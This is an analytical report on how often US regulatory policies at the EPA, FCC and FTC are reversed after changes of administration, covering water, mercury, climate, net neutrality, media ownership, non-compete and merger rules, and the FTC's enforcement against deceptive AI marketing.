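**The definition of protected waters.** The Clean Water Act protects "waters of the United States" but doesn't say which streams and wetlands qualify. Mondaq's *WOTUS Snapshots* counts five definitions issued by the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers, which jointly define the term. An appeals court blocked the broad 2015 definition nationwide within weeks of its taking effect. The block ended in 2018, after the Supreme Court ruled that challenges to the definition belonged in the trial courts, but rulings by individual judges kept the definition from applying in about half the states. The first Trump administration repealed it in 2019 and issued a narrower one in 2020, which a federal judge in Arizona struck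 down in August 2021.

Biden's agencies issued a new definition in January 2023. Four months later the Supreme Court ruled in *Sackett v. EPA* that the Clean Water Act protects wetlands only if they have a continuous surface connection to other protected waters, and the agencies narrowed their definition to match. The narrowed definition applies in 24 states and the pre-2015 definition in the other 26, according to *Defining Waters of the United States*, another tracker from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

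In November 2025 the Trump administration proposed a narrower definition of "waters of the United States" (WOTUS), which officials said would be the "final word". Seven months later the EPA sent the White House a supplement to that proposal, as E&E News reported in *EPA heads back to the drafting board on WOTUS rule*. By October 2026 the definition had reached the supplemental proposal stage but was still not final.

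**Mercury from power plants.** Before the EPA can regulate toxic air pollution from power plants, the Clean Air Act requires it to study whether doing so is "appropriate and necessary" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026). Clinton's EPA decided in December 2000 that it was. George W. Bush's EPA withdrew that finding in 2005 and set up a trading scheme for mercury, but the D.C. Circuit struck down both decisions in 2008. Obama's EPA published the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2012. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate, but the standards stayed in force while the EPA redid its finding.

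Trump's EPA withdrew the finding again in 2020 but kept the limits in place. Biden's EPA restored the finding in 2023 and tightened the limits in 2024. In February 2026 the second Trump administration repealed the 2024 changes and kept the 2012 limits. Environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit the next month.

The next table takes these four policies through the last three changes of president.

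| Policy | After 2017 | After 2021 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon limits | Reversed, 2019 | Reversed, 2024 | Mostly reversed, 2026 |
| Vehicle standards | Reversed, 2020 | Reversed, 2021 | Reversed, 2026 |
| Protected waters | Reversed, 2019 | Reversed, 2023 | Proposed |
| Mercury | Finding reversed, 2020; limits kept | Finding restored, 2023; limits tightened, 2024 | 2024 changes reversed; 2012 limits kept |

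The new administration finished a reversal of some kind in 11 of the 12 cases. Without the mercury cases, in which the 2012 limits survived each time, the count is eight of nine. Neither count is a base rate for EPA rules, because these policies are famous for changing so often. The counts are better evidence of what happens to a rule that has already changed a couple of times.

Reversals have also become faster. In Trump's first term, the EPA took between 29 and 39 months from the inauguration to finish the four reversals in the table. In his second, it finished the vehicle and mercury reversals in 13 months and the carbon limits reversal in 20. Finishing early gives an administration time to defend its repeals in court before it leaves office. Several of the first-term rules were still in litigation when Biden was elected, which made them easier to undo.

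Opponents have responded with more lawsuits. Challenges to federal rollbacks, funding freezes and similar actions made up 20% of American climate cases filed in 2025, up from 13% in Trump's first term, according to a London School of Economics analysis described in Inside Climate News' *Trump's 'Unprecedented' Regulatory Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Protective Climate Lawsuits* (2026).

### Removing the legal basis: the endangerment finding

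In December 2009 the EPA determined that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to the problem. This determination is known as the endangerment finding. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Section 202(a) of the act requires the EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger health or welfare, so the finding created a legal duty to regulate vehicle emissions. The EPA also cited the finding in its rules for power plants and in a separate finding on aircraft, according to *EPA Endangerment Finding Repeal Upends Federal Climate Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Jenner & Block.

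The finding survived two changes of party. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012, and the first Trump administration loosened the rules based on it but declined to revoke it. On the first day of his second term, Trump gave the EPA a month to recommend whether to keep the finding. Chemnick (2025), in *Trump gutted climate rules in 2025*, reports that the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, sent the White House a memo in February 2025 recommending that the EPA reconsider the finding and every rule that relied on it. The EPA proposed the repeal that summer and announced the final repeal of both the finding and the vehicle standards on February 12, 2026.

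The EPA's final reasoning was narrower than its proposal, in which the agency had also disputed the climate science, relying partly on a draft report from a small group of researchers sceptical of mainstream findings. In the final rule, the agency argued that section 202(a) does not cover pollution that causes harm through the global climate, and that vehicle standards would make no material difference to climate change in any case. Opponents call the second claim the futility argument.

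Dropping the scientific case made the repeal easier to defend, since the EPA no longer had to show that the evidence on warming had changed. It could also make the repeal harder to undo. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. If the justices accept the EPA's interpretation, a later administration cannot adopt the opposite one. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told Chemnick that no future EPA could then regulate carbon dioxide under the act.

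Repealing a single rule leaves that power intact. After Trump's EPA loosened the vehicle standards in 2020, Biden's EPA could replace them in 11 months because the finding was still in place. A new administration in 2029 would have to issue a new finding, defend it, and write new standards based on it, which could easily take most of a four-year term. If the Supreme Court had ruled by then that the EPA lacks this power, the administration would need a new law from Congress.

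The administration is extending the same argument to power plants. Alongside the September 2026 repeal, the EPA proposed to end all remaining greenhouse-gas standards for them, arguing that Congress never authorised it to regulate their emissions to address climate change. The EPA estimates that the proposal would save $370 million over 20 years, compared with up to $310 billion for the repeal. The proposal would do little to reduce utilities' costs now, so its main value to the administration is in preventing a successor from bringing the limits back. The standards it would end include the 2015 limits for new coal plants, which outlasted the first Trump administration.

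Opponents of the endangerment repeal sued within days. The plaintiffs include 17 health and environmental groups, 18 young people and about 20 states that sued later. Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit issued a schedule on April 22 that set dates for preliminary motions but not for the main briefs. Some challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case proceeds.

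On July 29 a large group of them asked for a 30-day pause so that the EPA could redo its futility analysis, as Menton reports in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). They argued that, after the proposal, the agency had replaced the analysis with one that used undisclosed methods and data. The parties had not begun to brief the merits by mid-August, so a ruling before 2027 is very unlikely.

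Menton suspects that the challengers want to keep the case open until a Democratic administration could take over in January 2029. Their objection to the new analysis may also be sincere, and a court could find it persuasive. Either way, the usual incentives are reversed, because the government needs a quick decision. Joe Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, told Chemnick that the Justice Department might have to ask for faster review to get the case to the Supreme Court in time.

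In these four policies, Supreme Court rulings have outlasted changes of administration better than rules have. Biden's EPA could not return to the Clean Power Plan after *West Virginia*, or to the 2015 definition of protected waters after *Sackett*. A ruling that upheld the endangerment repeal on its legal ground would limit later administrations in the same way, across a much larger area of policy.

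### Programmes that lasted

Some major EPA programmes have outlasted many changes of political control. The agency began limiting lead in petrol in 1973, under Nixon, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its approach in 1976. The limits came close to reversal early in Reagan's presidency, when a task force under Vice President George H. W. Bush put them on its list of rules to relax. The EPA tightened them instead, and in 1985 it ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% by the start of 1986. Its economists had estimated that the benefits, including fewer children with high levels of lead in their blood, would far exceed the costs. Congress later banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles from 1996.

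The acid-rain programme has lasted through six changes of the president's party, and no administration has tried to abolish it. Congress created it in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which George H. W. Bush proposed and signed. The law caps power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions at roughly half their 1980 level and gives the plants allowances they can trade. A plant that cuts its emissions cheaply can sell its spare allowances to one whose cuts would be expensive. The programme matters less now because later rules forced emissions far below the cap and the allowances lost most of their value.

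Both programmes had support from Congress, modest compliance costs, and benefits that the EPA could measure. Refiners and utilities had also finished most of the work within a few years, so they had little to gain from a repeal. I looked at only two cases and picked them because they lasted, so it is hard to say which of these conditions mattered most.

In 2005 George W. Bush's EPA applied the acid-rain programme's emissions trading to mercury, but Congress had not passed a law authorising it, and the D.C. Circuit struck the scheme down within three years. That suggests the acid-rain programme lasted partly because Congress had written it into law. The 2012 mercury limits are an ordinary rule that any later EPA could have tried to repeal, but they have survived two administrations that were hostile to them. By the time Trump first took office, coal plants had already installed the equipment,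 and utilities asked the EPA to leave the limits in place.

The second Trump administration has gone further and praised the 2012 limits. When the EPA repealed the 2024 changes, it called the 2012 limits "highly effective" and noted that mercury emissions from coal plants in 2021 were 90% below their level before the rule. *Trump admin lauds rule it once blamed for coal's decline* (Reilly, 2026) contrasts this praise with the first Trump administration's position and with years of claims by Republicans and industry that such rules destroy jobs. Repealing the 2024 changes still saved utilities money, because those changes would have brought new costs from 2028.

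## How often has the Federal Communications Commission reversed itself?

The FCC reversed its broadband policy after three of the four changes in the president's party since 2005. Across three of its other well-known policies, it reversed itself after only three of 24 such changes. The broadband policy concerns net neutrality, the principle that companies selling internet access should not control how customers use the connection or favour some websites over others. A provider would violate it by blocking a rival's video service, slowing it down, or charging websites for faster delivery.

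### What it means to class broadband as a utility

The FCC's power to enforce net neutrality depends on which of two legal categories broadband belongs to. Congress defined both in 1996, when it amended the Communications Act of 1934. A "telecommunications service", modelled on telephone service, carries information of the user's choosing, unchanged, between points the user picks. Companies that provide one are common carriers under Title II of the Act, a status lawmakers adapted from the rules for railways and public utilities. They must charge reasonable rates, treat customers alike, let other carriers connect to their networks, and pay into a fund that subsidises service.

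An "information service" lets customers store, retrieve or process information, as a website does. The FCC has little power over companies that provide one. Courts treat information services and telecommunications services as mutually exclusive categories (Linebaugh, 2022, *Net Neutrality Law*). Broadband resembles both, since providers carry other companies' data and customers use the connection to retrieve stored information.

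The FCC can move broadband into Title II without regulating it as a full utility, because it can waive requirements it considers unnecessary. In 2015 it waived 30 sections of the statute and more than 700 rules. In 2024 it again declined to regulate prices.

### Twenty years of net neutrality

For the steps up to 2017, the dates and most of the votes below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Net Neutrality Debate* (2021). The 2024 vote comes from the FCC's announcement that day (FCC 2024). The months run from the last change in the president's party to the commission's final vote.

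| Step | Chair's party | Vote | Months | Court result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: four principles | Republican | 4–0 | 55 | Enforcement rejected, 2010 |
| 2010: first binding rules | Democratic | 3–2 | 23 | Mostly struck down, 2014 |
| 2015: Title II and stricter rules | Democratic | 3–2 | 73 | Upheld, 2016 |
| 2017: repeal | Republican | 3–2 | 11 | Mostly upheld, 2019 |
| 2024: restoration | Democratic | 3–2 | 39 | Blocked in August 2024, struck down in January 2025 |

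Net neutrality had bipartisan support at first. In August 2005, two Republican and two Democratic commissioners adopted four principles, under which consumers were entitled to reach lawful content, run the applications they chose, connect harmless devices, and have competing providers to choose from. The FCC (2005) said at the time that these were not rules. On the same day, it classed phone companies' broadband as an information service, as it already had cable broadband. Three years later the Republican chairman, Kevin Martin, joined two Democrats in ruling that Comcast had violated the principles by blocking file-sharing connections. The D.C. Circuit overturned that decision in April 2010 because the FCC had not tied it to any duty in the statute.

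Democrats controlled the commission by then. They kept the Republican classification but turned the principles into binding rules that banned blocking and, for fixed-line providers, unreasonable discrimination. Verizon sued, and in January 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down both bans, ruling that the FCC could not treat providers as common carriers after classifying them as something else. The court upheld only a requirement that providers disclose how they manage their networks.

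After that loss, the FCC could restore strong rules only by moving broadband into Title II. Chairman Tom Wheeler first looked for another route. President Obama publicly urged the Title II approach in November 2014, and the commission adopted it in February 2015. The biggest change in the sequence therefore came six years into a presidency, after a court defeat.

Trump's first FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, had a majority from the start and finished repealing the 2015 order in December 2017. In 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but the House never considered the resolution. Democrats won the House that November, and in April 2019 it voted 232–190 to restore the order, but the Republican Senate never voted on the bill. Congress had succeeded in reversing the FCC in 2017, when one party held both chambers and the presidency and cancelled the agency's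 broadband privacy rules, adopted the previous October, before they had fully taken effect.

Biden's FCC took 39 months to restore the rules, mainly because it had two members from each party for most of that time. Democrats gained a majority only when the Senate confirmed Anna Gomez in September 2023, according to JD Supra's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality*. The commission voted seven months later. Both parties acted within a year of gaining a majority, faster than most of the EPA reversals described above. Net neutrality decisions depend largely on a legal classification and need less technical work than a pollution standard.

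The president's party has changed four times since the FCC adopted the 2005 principles, and the commission reversed its predecessors' policy after the first three. That is a reversal rate of 75%, with an average delay of 41 months. The 2009 change is a doubtful case, because Obama's FCC kept the old classification for six years. If 2009 is counted as no reversal, the rate falls to 50% and the average delay to 25 months.

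The FCC did not need to reverse its 2024 rules after political control changed in 2025, because the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had thrown them out 18 days before Trump took office. An FCC bureau deleted their text that July without public comment. *Delete, Delete, Delete*, the notice published in August, states that the rules "never went into effect" (FCC, 2025). The same order removed telephone rules that another court had struck down about 25 years earlier. A researcher who counted deletions from the federal rulebook would record a quick repeal of the 2024 rules in 2025, although they had never bound anyone.

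### How the Sixth Circuit may have ended the cycle

For years, the FCC could change how it classified broadband because courts accepted either classification under the *Chevron* doctrine of deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court later ended in *Loper Bright*. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to accept the FCC's view that cable broadband was an information service, and said the agency could change its position if it justified the change. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to move broadband into Title II, and in 2019 it upheld the decision to move it out, although Congress had not changed the definitions.

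The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024, two months after the FCC voted to restore the rules. Providers had sued in several circuits, and a judicial panel assigned the combined case to the Sixth Circuit, which refused the FCC's request to move it to the D.C. Circuit. On July 12, ten days before most of the rules would have taken effect, the court paused them, according to DWT's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025).

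The final ruling, the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), was unanimous. The law defines an information service as "the offering of a capability" for retrieving, storing or processing information. The judges held that a provider meets this definition if customers can use its connection to retrieve, for example, a film from Netflix's servers, even if the provider processes no information itself. They concluded that broadband is an information service, so the FCC cannot impose net neutrality through Title II. They wrote that applying *Loper Bright* would let them "end the FCC's vacillations".

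The FCC had objected that this reasoning would make the telephone an information service too, since callers retrieve information from each other. The judges answered that Congress meant recorded information, such as data on a computer, whereas a phone company only transmits what a speaker creates. Free Press (2025), an advocacy group that joined the case to defend the rules, calls this distinction baffling. It points out that phone calls now also travel as binary code and that much internet traffic is live speech. This part of the opinion looks the most open to challenge in a later case.

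The ruling binds courts only in the Sixth Circuit, so a future Democratic majority at the FCC could adopt a new order and hope to defend it in another circuit. But the FCC would have little precedent to rely on. The Sixth Circuit held that *Brand X* protected only the specific order the Supreme Court had reviewed. By the same reasoning, the D.C. Circuit's 2016 decision protects only the 2015 order, which the FCC has since repealed. Providers could also sue in the Sixth Circuit again. A new order is unlikely before January 2029, when the Republican president's term ends.

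The Supreme Court could still settle the question, but Free Press and its allies let the deadline to appeal pass in August 2025. Free Press explained that Justice Brett Kavanaugh had argued, as an appeals judge, that Congress had not authorised the 2015 rules and that they violated the First Amendment. A Supreme Court ruling on either ground could have done more damage than the Sixth Circuit's reading of one definition. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) reports that Andrew Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, another of the groups, expects to bring the issue to the justices in a future case.

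Congress could change how broadband is classified more securely by rewriting the definition in the law. A 2022 bill would have classified broadband as a telecommunications service, but it never became law. A similar bill would now need 60 Senate votes and the signature of a president whose appointees oppose the policy.

California, Washington and New York have also preserved net neutrality by adopting their own measures. Appeals courts have held that the FCC cannot preempt, or displace, state law in an area it has no power to regulate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025). Classifying broadband as an information service therefore weakened the FCC's ability to override state laws as well as its authority over providers. California has told the federal government that it will accept $1.8 billion in broadband money and keep enforcing its law, as Law360's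 *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reports. A national provider can therefore face net neutrality rules in the most populous state even when there are no federal ones.

### Three policies that changed less often

**The fairness doctrine.** From 1949 the FCC required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and to give contrasting views a reasonable hearing. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969. Reagan's FCC concluded in 1985 that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy, and abolished it in August 1987, six and a half years after Reagan took office. Congress had passed a bill that summer to write the doctrine into law, but Reagan vetoed it.

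The FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987. Democrats have since won the presidency back from Republicans three times, but no FCC has restored it. Opinion in Congress moved against the doctrine, and in 2007 a Democratic House voted 309–115 to bar the FCC from spending money to restore it. Talk radio had grown up without the doctrine, and its hosts and listeners would have fought its return. Cable and the internet had also weakened the argument that a few stations controlled the public's access to opinion. In 2011 Obama's FCC removed the last of the doctrine's text from the rulebook.

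The FCC has long restricted how many stations one company can own, and in 1975 it barred new combinations of a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market. Republican majorities voted to loosen or repeal the newspaper ban in 2003, 2007 and 2017, but the Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, blocked the change each time. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Third Circuit in April 2021, so the 2017 repeal took effect under Biden. His FCC did not restore the ban, although it kept most of the remaining local limits.

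In 2003 the FCC voted to raise the cap on national television ownership, letting one company reach 45% of households instead of 35%. After a public outcry, Congress set the cap at 39% early in 2004. The cap stayed there through the next three changes of party, but the FCC reversed itself on how to measure a company's reach. In 2016 Democrats on the commission ended a discount that counted only half the audience of some stations, and Republicans restored it in April 2017, three months after Trump took office. By 2025 the FCC, under chairman Brendan Carr, was considering eliminating the cap. The advocacy group Free Press argues that only Congress can do so.

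**Spectrum auctions.** In 1993 Congress authorised the FCC to auction licences to use the airwaves, which the agency had previously awarded through hearings or lotteries. The FCC has held auctions under both parties since then, raising more than $200 billion. Its authority to hold them lapsed in March 2023 because of a dispute in Congress, partly over airwaves the military uses, and Congress renewed it in July 2025. The auctions raise money for the Treasury, and the winners use their licences to build networks, so neither party has much reason to end them.

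### Where net neutrality misleads a forecaster

The next table shows how many times the president's party has changed since each policy began, and after how many of those changes the FCC voted for a reversal. The newspaper ban has two such changes, with votes in 2003 and 2017, because the 2007 vote followed the same change of party as the 2003 vote.

| Policy | Began | Changes of party | Followed by a reversal |
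|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | 2005 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness doctrine | 1949 | 11 | 1 |
| Newspaper ownership ban | 1975 | 8 | 2 |
| Spectrum auctions | 1993 | 5 | 0 |

A forecast based only on net neutrality would put the chance of reversal at three in four for each change of party, but the rate for the other policies is one in eight. All three policies are prominent and were not randomly sampled, so one in eight is not a base rate for the FCC. Routine technical rules, which make up most of its work, probably change with the president's party even less often.

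Counting votes also exaggerates how much the law changed. The net neutrality rules based on Title II were in force only from June 2015 to June 2018. Jeffrey Sutton, the Sixth Circuit's chief judge, wrote in 2024 that the lighter classification had been in place for "all but three of the last twenty-eight years". The FCC voted to restore the rules in 2024, but they never took effect.

The president's party also mattered less in this case than it might seem. A court defeat pushed the FCC to adopt Title II rules in 2015, and another court struck down the 2024 rules before the new administration could act. Similarly, Biden's FCC revived a rule in 2024 requiring broadcasters to report their employees' race and sex, the Fifth Circuit struck it down in 2025, and the FCC then formally removed it, according to Law360's *FCC Officially Ditches Race, Ethnicity, Gender Reporting Reqs*. In both cases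 the Republican commission only had to delete the text of rules that a court had already ended.

A new Democratic majority at the commission would still want to restore the rules, but it would now have to persuade a court that Title II is the best reading of the law. The earlier reversals happened when judges accepted either reading, so the pattern may not continue after a Democrat next wins the presidency.

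## Which Federal Trade Commission doctrines change with its leadership, and which last?

The FTC has judged deceptive advertising by the same test since 1983. After four of the last six changes in the president's party, the new administration kept the other party's merger guidelines. The FTC's policies on the extent of its power over competition have not lasted as well. A 2015 policy on unfair methods of competition lasted six years, and a 2024 ban on non-compete clauses never took effect.

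### Unfair methods of competition

Section 5 of the FTC Act of 1914 forbids "unfair methods of competition" without defining them. The ban reaches further than the main antitrust laws, the Sherman and Clayton Acts, but commissioners disagree about how much further. In August 2015 they voted 4–1, with one Republican on each side, to issue a short policy statement. It committed the agency to judge conduct by its effect on consumers, to weigh harm to competition against gains in efficiency, and to be reluctant to use Section 5 where the Sherman and Clayton Acts were enough.

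The Republicans who ran the FTC in Trump's first term left the statement alone, but it had little effect. The commission never tested it in practice, according to Heather (2026), who handles antitrust for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

On July 1, 2021, two weeks after Lina Khan became chair, the three Democratic commissioners outvoted the two Republicans and withdrew the statement. They called it shortsighted, and the agency's announcement described it as a constraint on the FTC's power to stop anticompetitive tactics (FTC 2021). The commission had no policy on the subject for 16 months, until it adopted a broader one on November 10, 2022, by a 3–1 vote. The only Republican, Christine Wilson, dissented (JD Supra). Under the new statement, the FTC could act against coercive, exploitative or predatory conduct that tended to harm competition, without proving that the firm had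 market power or that the harm had happened. In *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, Khan argued that Congress had created a new law in 1914 as well as a new agency to enforce it.

Republicans took over the FTC in January 2025 and do not seem in a hurry to write a third version of its Section 5 statement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026), published in April, was still proposing what should come next. It complained that unclear criteria raise compliance costs and discourage legitimate competition. In September, Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner, set out an ambitious plan to use the Section 5 power, according to Law360's *FTC's Meador Wants To Reassert Standalone Authority*. Each party may object more to how the other uses the power than to the power itself. If so, the next change is likely to be in the FTC's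 choice of targets, which a count of withdrawn statements would miss.

### The ban on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause stops workers from joining or starting a rival business after they leave a job. The FTC estimated that such clauses bind about 30 million people, one American worker in five. It proposed a ban in January 2023 and received more than 26,000 comments, over 25,000 in favour, according to J. J. Keller's *Federal Trade Commission takes steps to vacate noncompete rule*. On April 23, 2024, the FTC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans and banned nearly all non-competes from that September. The Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, argued that Congress had never given the FTC authority to issue such a rule. In August a federal judge in Texas agreed and set the ban aside nationwide.

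Khan's FTC appealed. Ferguson became chairman after the change of president, and in March 2025 the agency asked two appeals courts to pause the cases for 120 days. In July it obtained another 60 days. On September 5, the last working day before that pause ran out, the commission voted 3–1 to drop its appeals and accept the Texas ruling, as described in Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025). Ferguson and Holyoak called the rule's illegality "patently obvious". Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the one Democrat, had returned to her seat two days earlier under a court order. In her *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2025), she accused her colleagues of giving up on years of work to protect workers.

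The vote had no immediate effect on employers, because the judge had blocked the rule more than a year earlier, but it ended any chance that an appeals court would revive it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court had raised, without answering, the question of whether a court that strikes down a rule can do so for everyone or only for the parties in the case. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the FTC's withdrawal delayed an answer. A future commission that wanted a national ban would now probably have to write a new rule and defend its authority again.

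The Republican majority kept a narrower version of the policy. Gibson Dunn's *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* (2025) describes the vote as a shift to cases against individual employers. The day before the vote, the FTC accused Gateway Services, a pet-cremation company, of imposing non-competes on nearly all its workers.

### Merger guidelines: the case for stability

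The FTC and the Justice Department publish joint guidelines on how they decide whether a merger breaks the law. The guidelines are not legally binding, but firms plan deals around them and judges often cite them. The table covers the guidelines on mergers between competitors, which the agencies first issued together in 1992.

| Change of party | Guidelines inherited | What the new administration did |
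|---|---|---|
| 1993, to Clinton | 1992 | Kept them; revised part in 1997 |
| 2001, to George W. Bush | 1997 | Kept them |
| 2009, to Obama | 1997 | Replaced them in 2010 |
| 2017, to Trump | 2010 | Kept them |
| 2021, to Biden | 2010 | Replaced them in 2023 |
| 2025, to Trump | 2023 | Kept them |

The 2023 merger guidelines, in the last row, were the surprise. An all-Democratic commission approved them 3–0, as the law firm Vedder Price notes, and they made many more mergers suspect. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the squares. If six firms hold 30, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10% of a market, the score is 2,000. A merger of two of the smallest raises it by 200 to 2,200. Under the 2010 guidelines the agencies would have looked closely at that deal but would not have presumed it harmful, because the presumption began above 2,500.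 The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800 with a rise of more than 100, so the agencies now start by presuming that the same deal is illegal.

In *Merger Guidelines*, a memo dated February 18, 2025, Ferguson (2025) told FTC staff to keep using the 2023 guidelines. He wrote that businesses cannot plan around guidelines that are "one election away from rescission", and that rewriting them takes the agencies' time and damages their credibility. He also thought most of the text restated earlier guidelines and court decisions. The Justice Department sent its antitrust staff a similar memo the same day. In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI deals, according to Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*.

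Ferguson described this history as stability under both parties, though all three revisions in the table came under Democratic presidents, and Republicans have kept whatever they inherited. With only three Republican transitions, it is hard to say whether that is a pattern or a coincidence. If it is a pattern, the 2023 guidelines are less likely to be revised before January 2029 than they would be under a Democratic president who wanted to go further.

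Two former FTC commissioners argued for continuity in the early 2000s. Thomas Leary, in *The Essential Stability of Merger Policy in the United States* (2002), argued that the core of merger policy had changed little between administrations, whatever the campaign rhetoric. William Kovacic, in *The Modern Evolution of U.S. Competition Policy Enforcement Norms* (2003), disputed the popular account that enforcement swung like a pendulum from too much in the 1960s and 1970s to too little in the 1980s, then settled in a sensible middle. He thought this account ignored how much each set of officials had built on the work of the last.

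The record since then fits them well on the main merger guidelines but poorly on other antitrust guidance. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank that wanted the 2023 guidelines withdrawn, lists counterexamples. In 2009 Obama's Justice Department withdrew a report on monopolies that the Bush administration had published less than a year earlier. In 2021 Biden's FTC withdrew guidelines on mergers between firms and their suppliers after little more than a year. ITIF argued that the 2023 guidelines were themselves a product of this partisan cycle, and that keeping them would reward it.

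Since then, the agencies have withdrawn at least one more document, the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that had stood since 2000. They did so in December 2024, weeks before Trump took office. Trump's officials began asking for ideas for a replacement in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The two documents that lasted about a year both came from the final year of a Republican presidency and were withdrawn before firms or courts had come to rely on them. Leary and Kovacic seem right about established guidance, but a forecaster should expect guidance issued near the end of an administration to be much less likely to last.

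The FTC kept the guidelines but changed Biden's merger policy in other ways. Its new leadership has told companies that it no longer aims to deter mergers in general, according to The App Association (2026), a trade group for software firms. The FTC has also stopped challenging mergers before its own administrative judges and now challenges them only in federal court, Law360 reported in September 2026.

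The FTC's leadership under Trump defended a longer merger-filing form that the commission had approved 5–0 under Khan, Biden's chair. But a Texas judge struck the form down, and the FTC and the Justice Department are now considering a new rule to replace it, according to Koenig (2026), *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*.

### Deception, and the one AI order the FTC set aside

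Section 5 also forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Since 1983 the FTC has treated a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. That test has lasted through six changes in the president's party, and the FTC used it when it began bringing cases over AI.

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of five cases called Operation AI Comply. One was against Rytr, whose writing assistant could draft customer reviews. According to the FTC, a user could enter a few words and get a review full of details the user had never supplied, and some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The agency accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive and of an unfair practice. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented in September and again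 on December 16, when the outgoing majority made the order final.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission cancelled the Rytr order on December 22, a year and six days after it became final. This was the first FTC action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador, by then the only commissioners, argued that courts hold a supplier responsible for a customer's deception when the supplier writes the misleading material itself, sells something deceptive by nature, or knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use its product to deceive. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr wrote false marketing, and it had conceded that the tool could produce an honest first draft. It also had not alleged that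 Rytr knew of any fraud or that anyone had published a fake review. They thought the unfairness claim failed because the FTC had shown no likely injury to consumers. They concluded that the order corrected no violation and so had no benefit that could justify any burden on AI development.

Ferguson had made the same point in 2024, when he said the theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and billboards. The majority at the time answered that a service for inventing testimonials, unlike a pencil, has almost no legitimate use. In 2025 no commissioner was left to make that argument, and Rytr had good reason to consent.

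The commission set aside the Rytr order based on the same complaint and no new facts. The FTC Act lets it reopen an order when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it, and Ferguson and Meador relied on the public interest. They noted that this takes no stronger showing than issuing the order did. By that standard, a new majority can cancel almost any order whose legal theory it rejects, provided the firm agrees. The law firm Hogan Lovells nevertheless called the step unusual in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*.

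The FTC kept its cases against firms that exaggerated what their AI could do. Ferguson and Meador named DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement they would continue. The table lists the DoNotPay case and three others that the Republican-led commission finished or started in 2025.

| Firm | What it told customers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | Order final in January 2025; cited with approval that December |
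| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards | Order final in April 2025 |
| Ascend Ecom | AI-powered online stores would earn buyers a steady income | Settled in June 2025 |
| Workado | Its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | New case in April 2025; order final that August |

The commissioners' original votes would have predicted most of these outcomes. Rytr was the only Operation AI Comply case that the Republicans voted against. They also opposed the non-compete ban, which they later dropped, and supported the merger-filing form, which they later defended. The main exception is the 2023 merger guidelines, which survived even though no Republican voted for them. A firm that wants to know whether an FTC policy will last can start by checking who dissented.

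The FTC can put an unchanged test to new uses. In July 2026 it took comments on a draft policy on the accuracy of AI answers, based on its power over deception. Masnick (2026), in *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, argues that the real aim is to punish AI companies for answers that offend the administration. He is a fierce critic of Ferguson, and the proposal was still a draft when he wrote. But if he is right, the deception doctrine, which has been the most stable on paper, will have changed a good deal for AI developers.

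### After *Slaughter*: how fast can a commission change?

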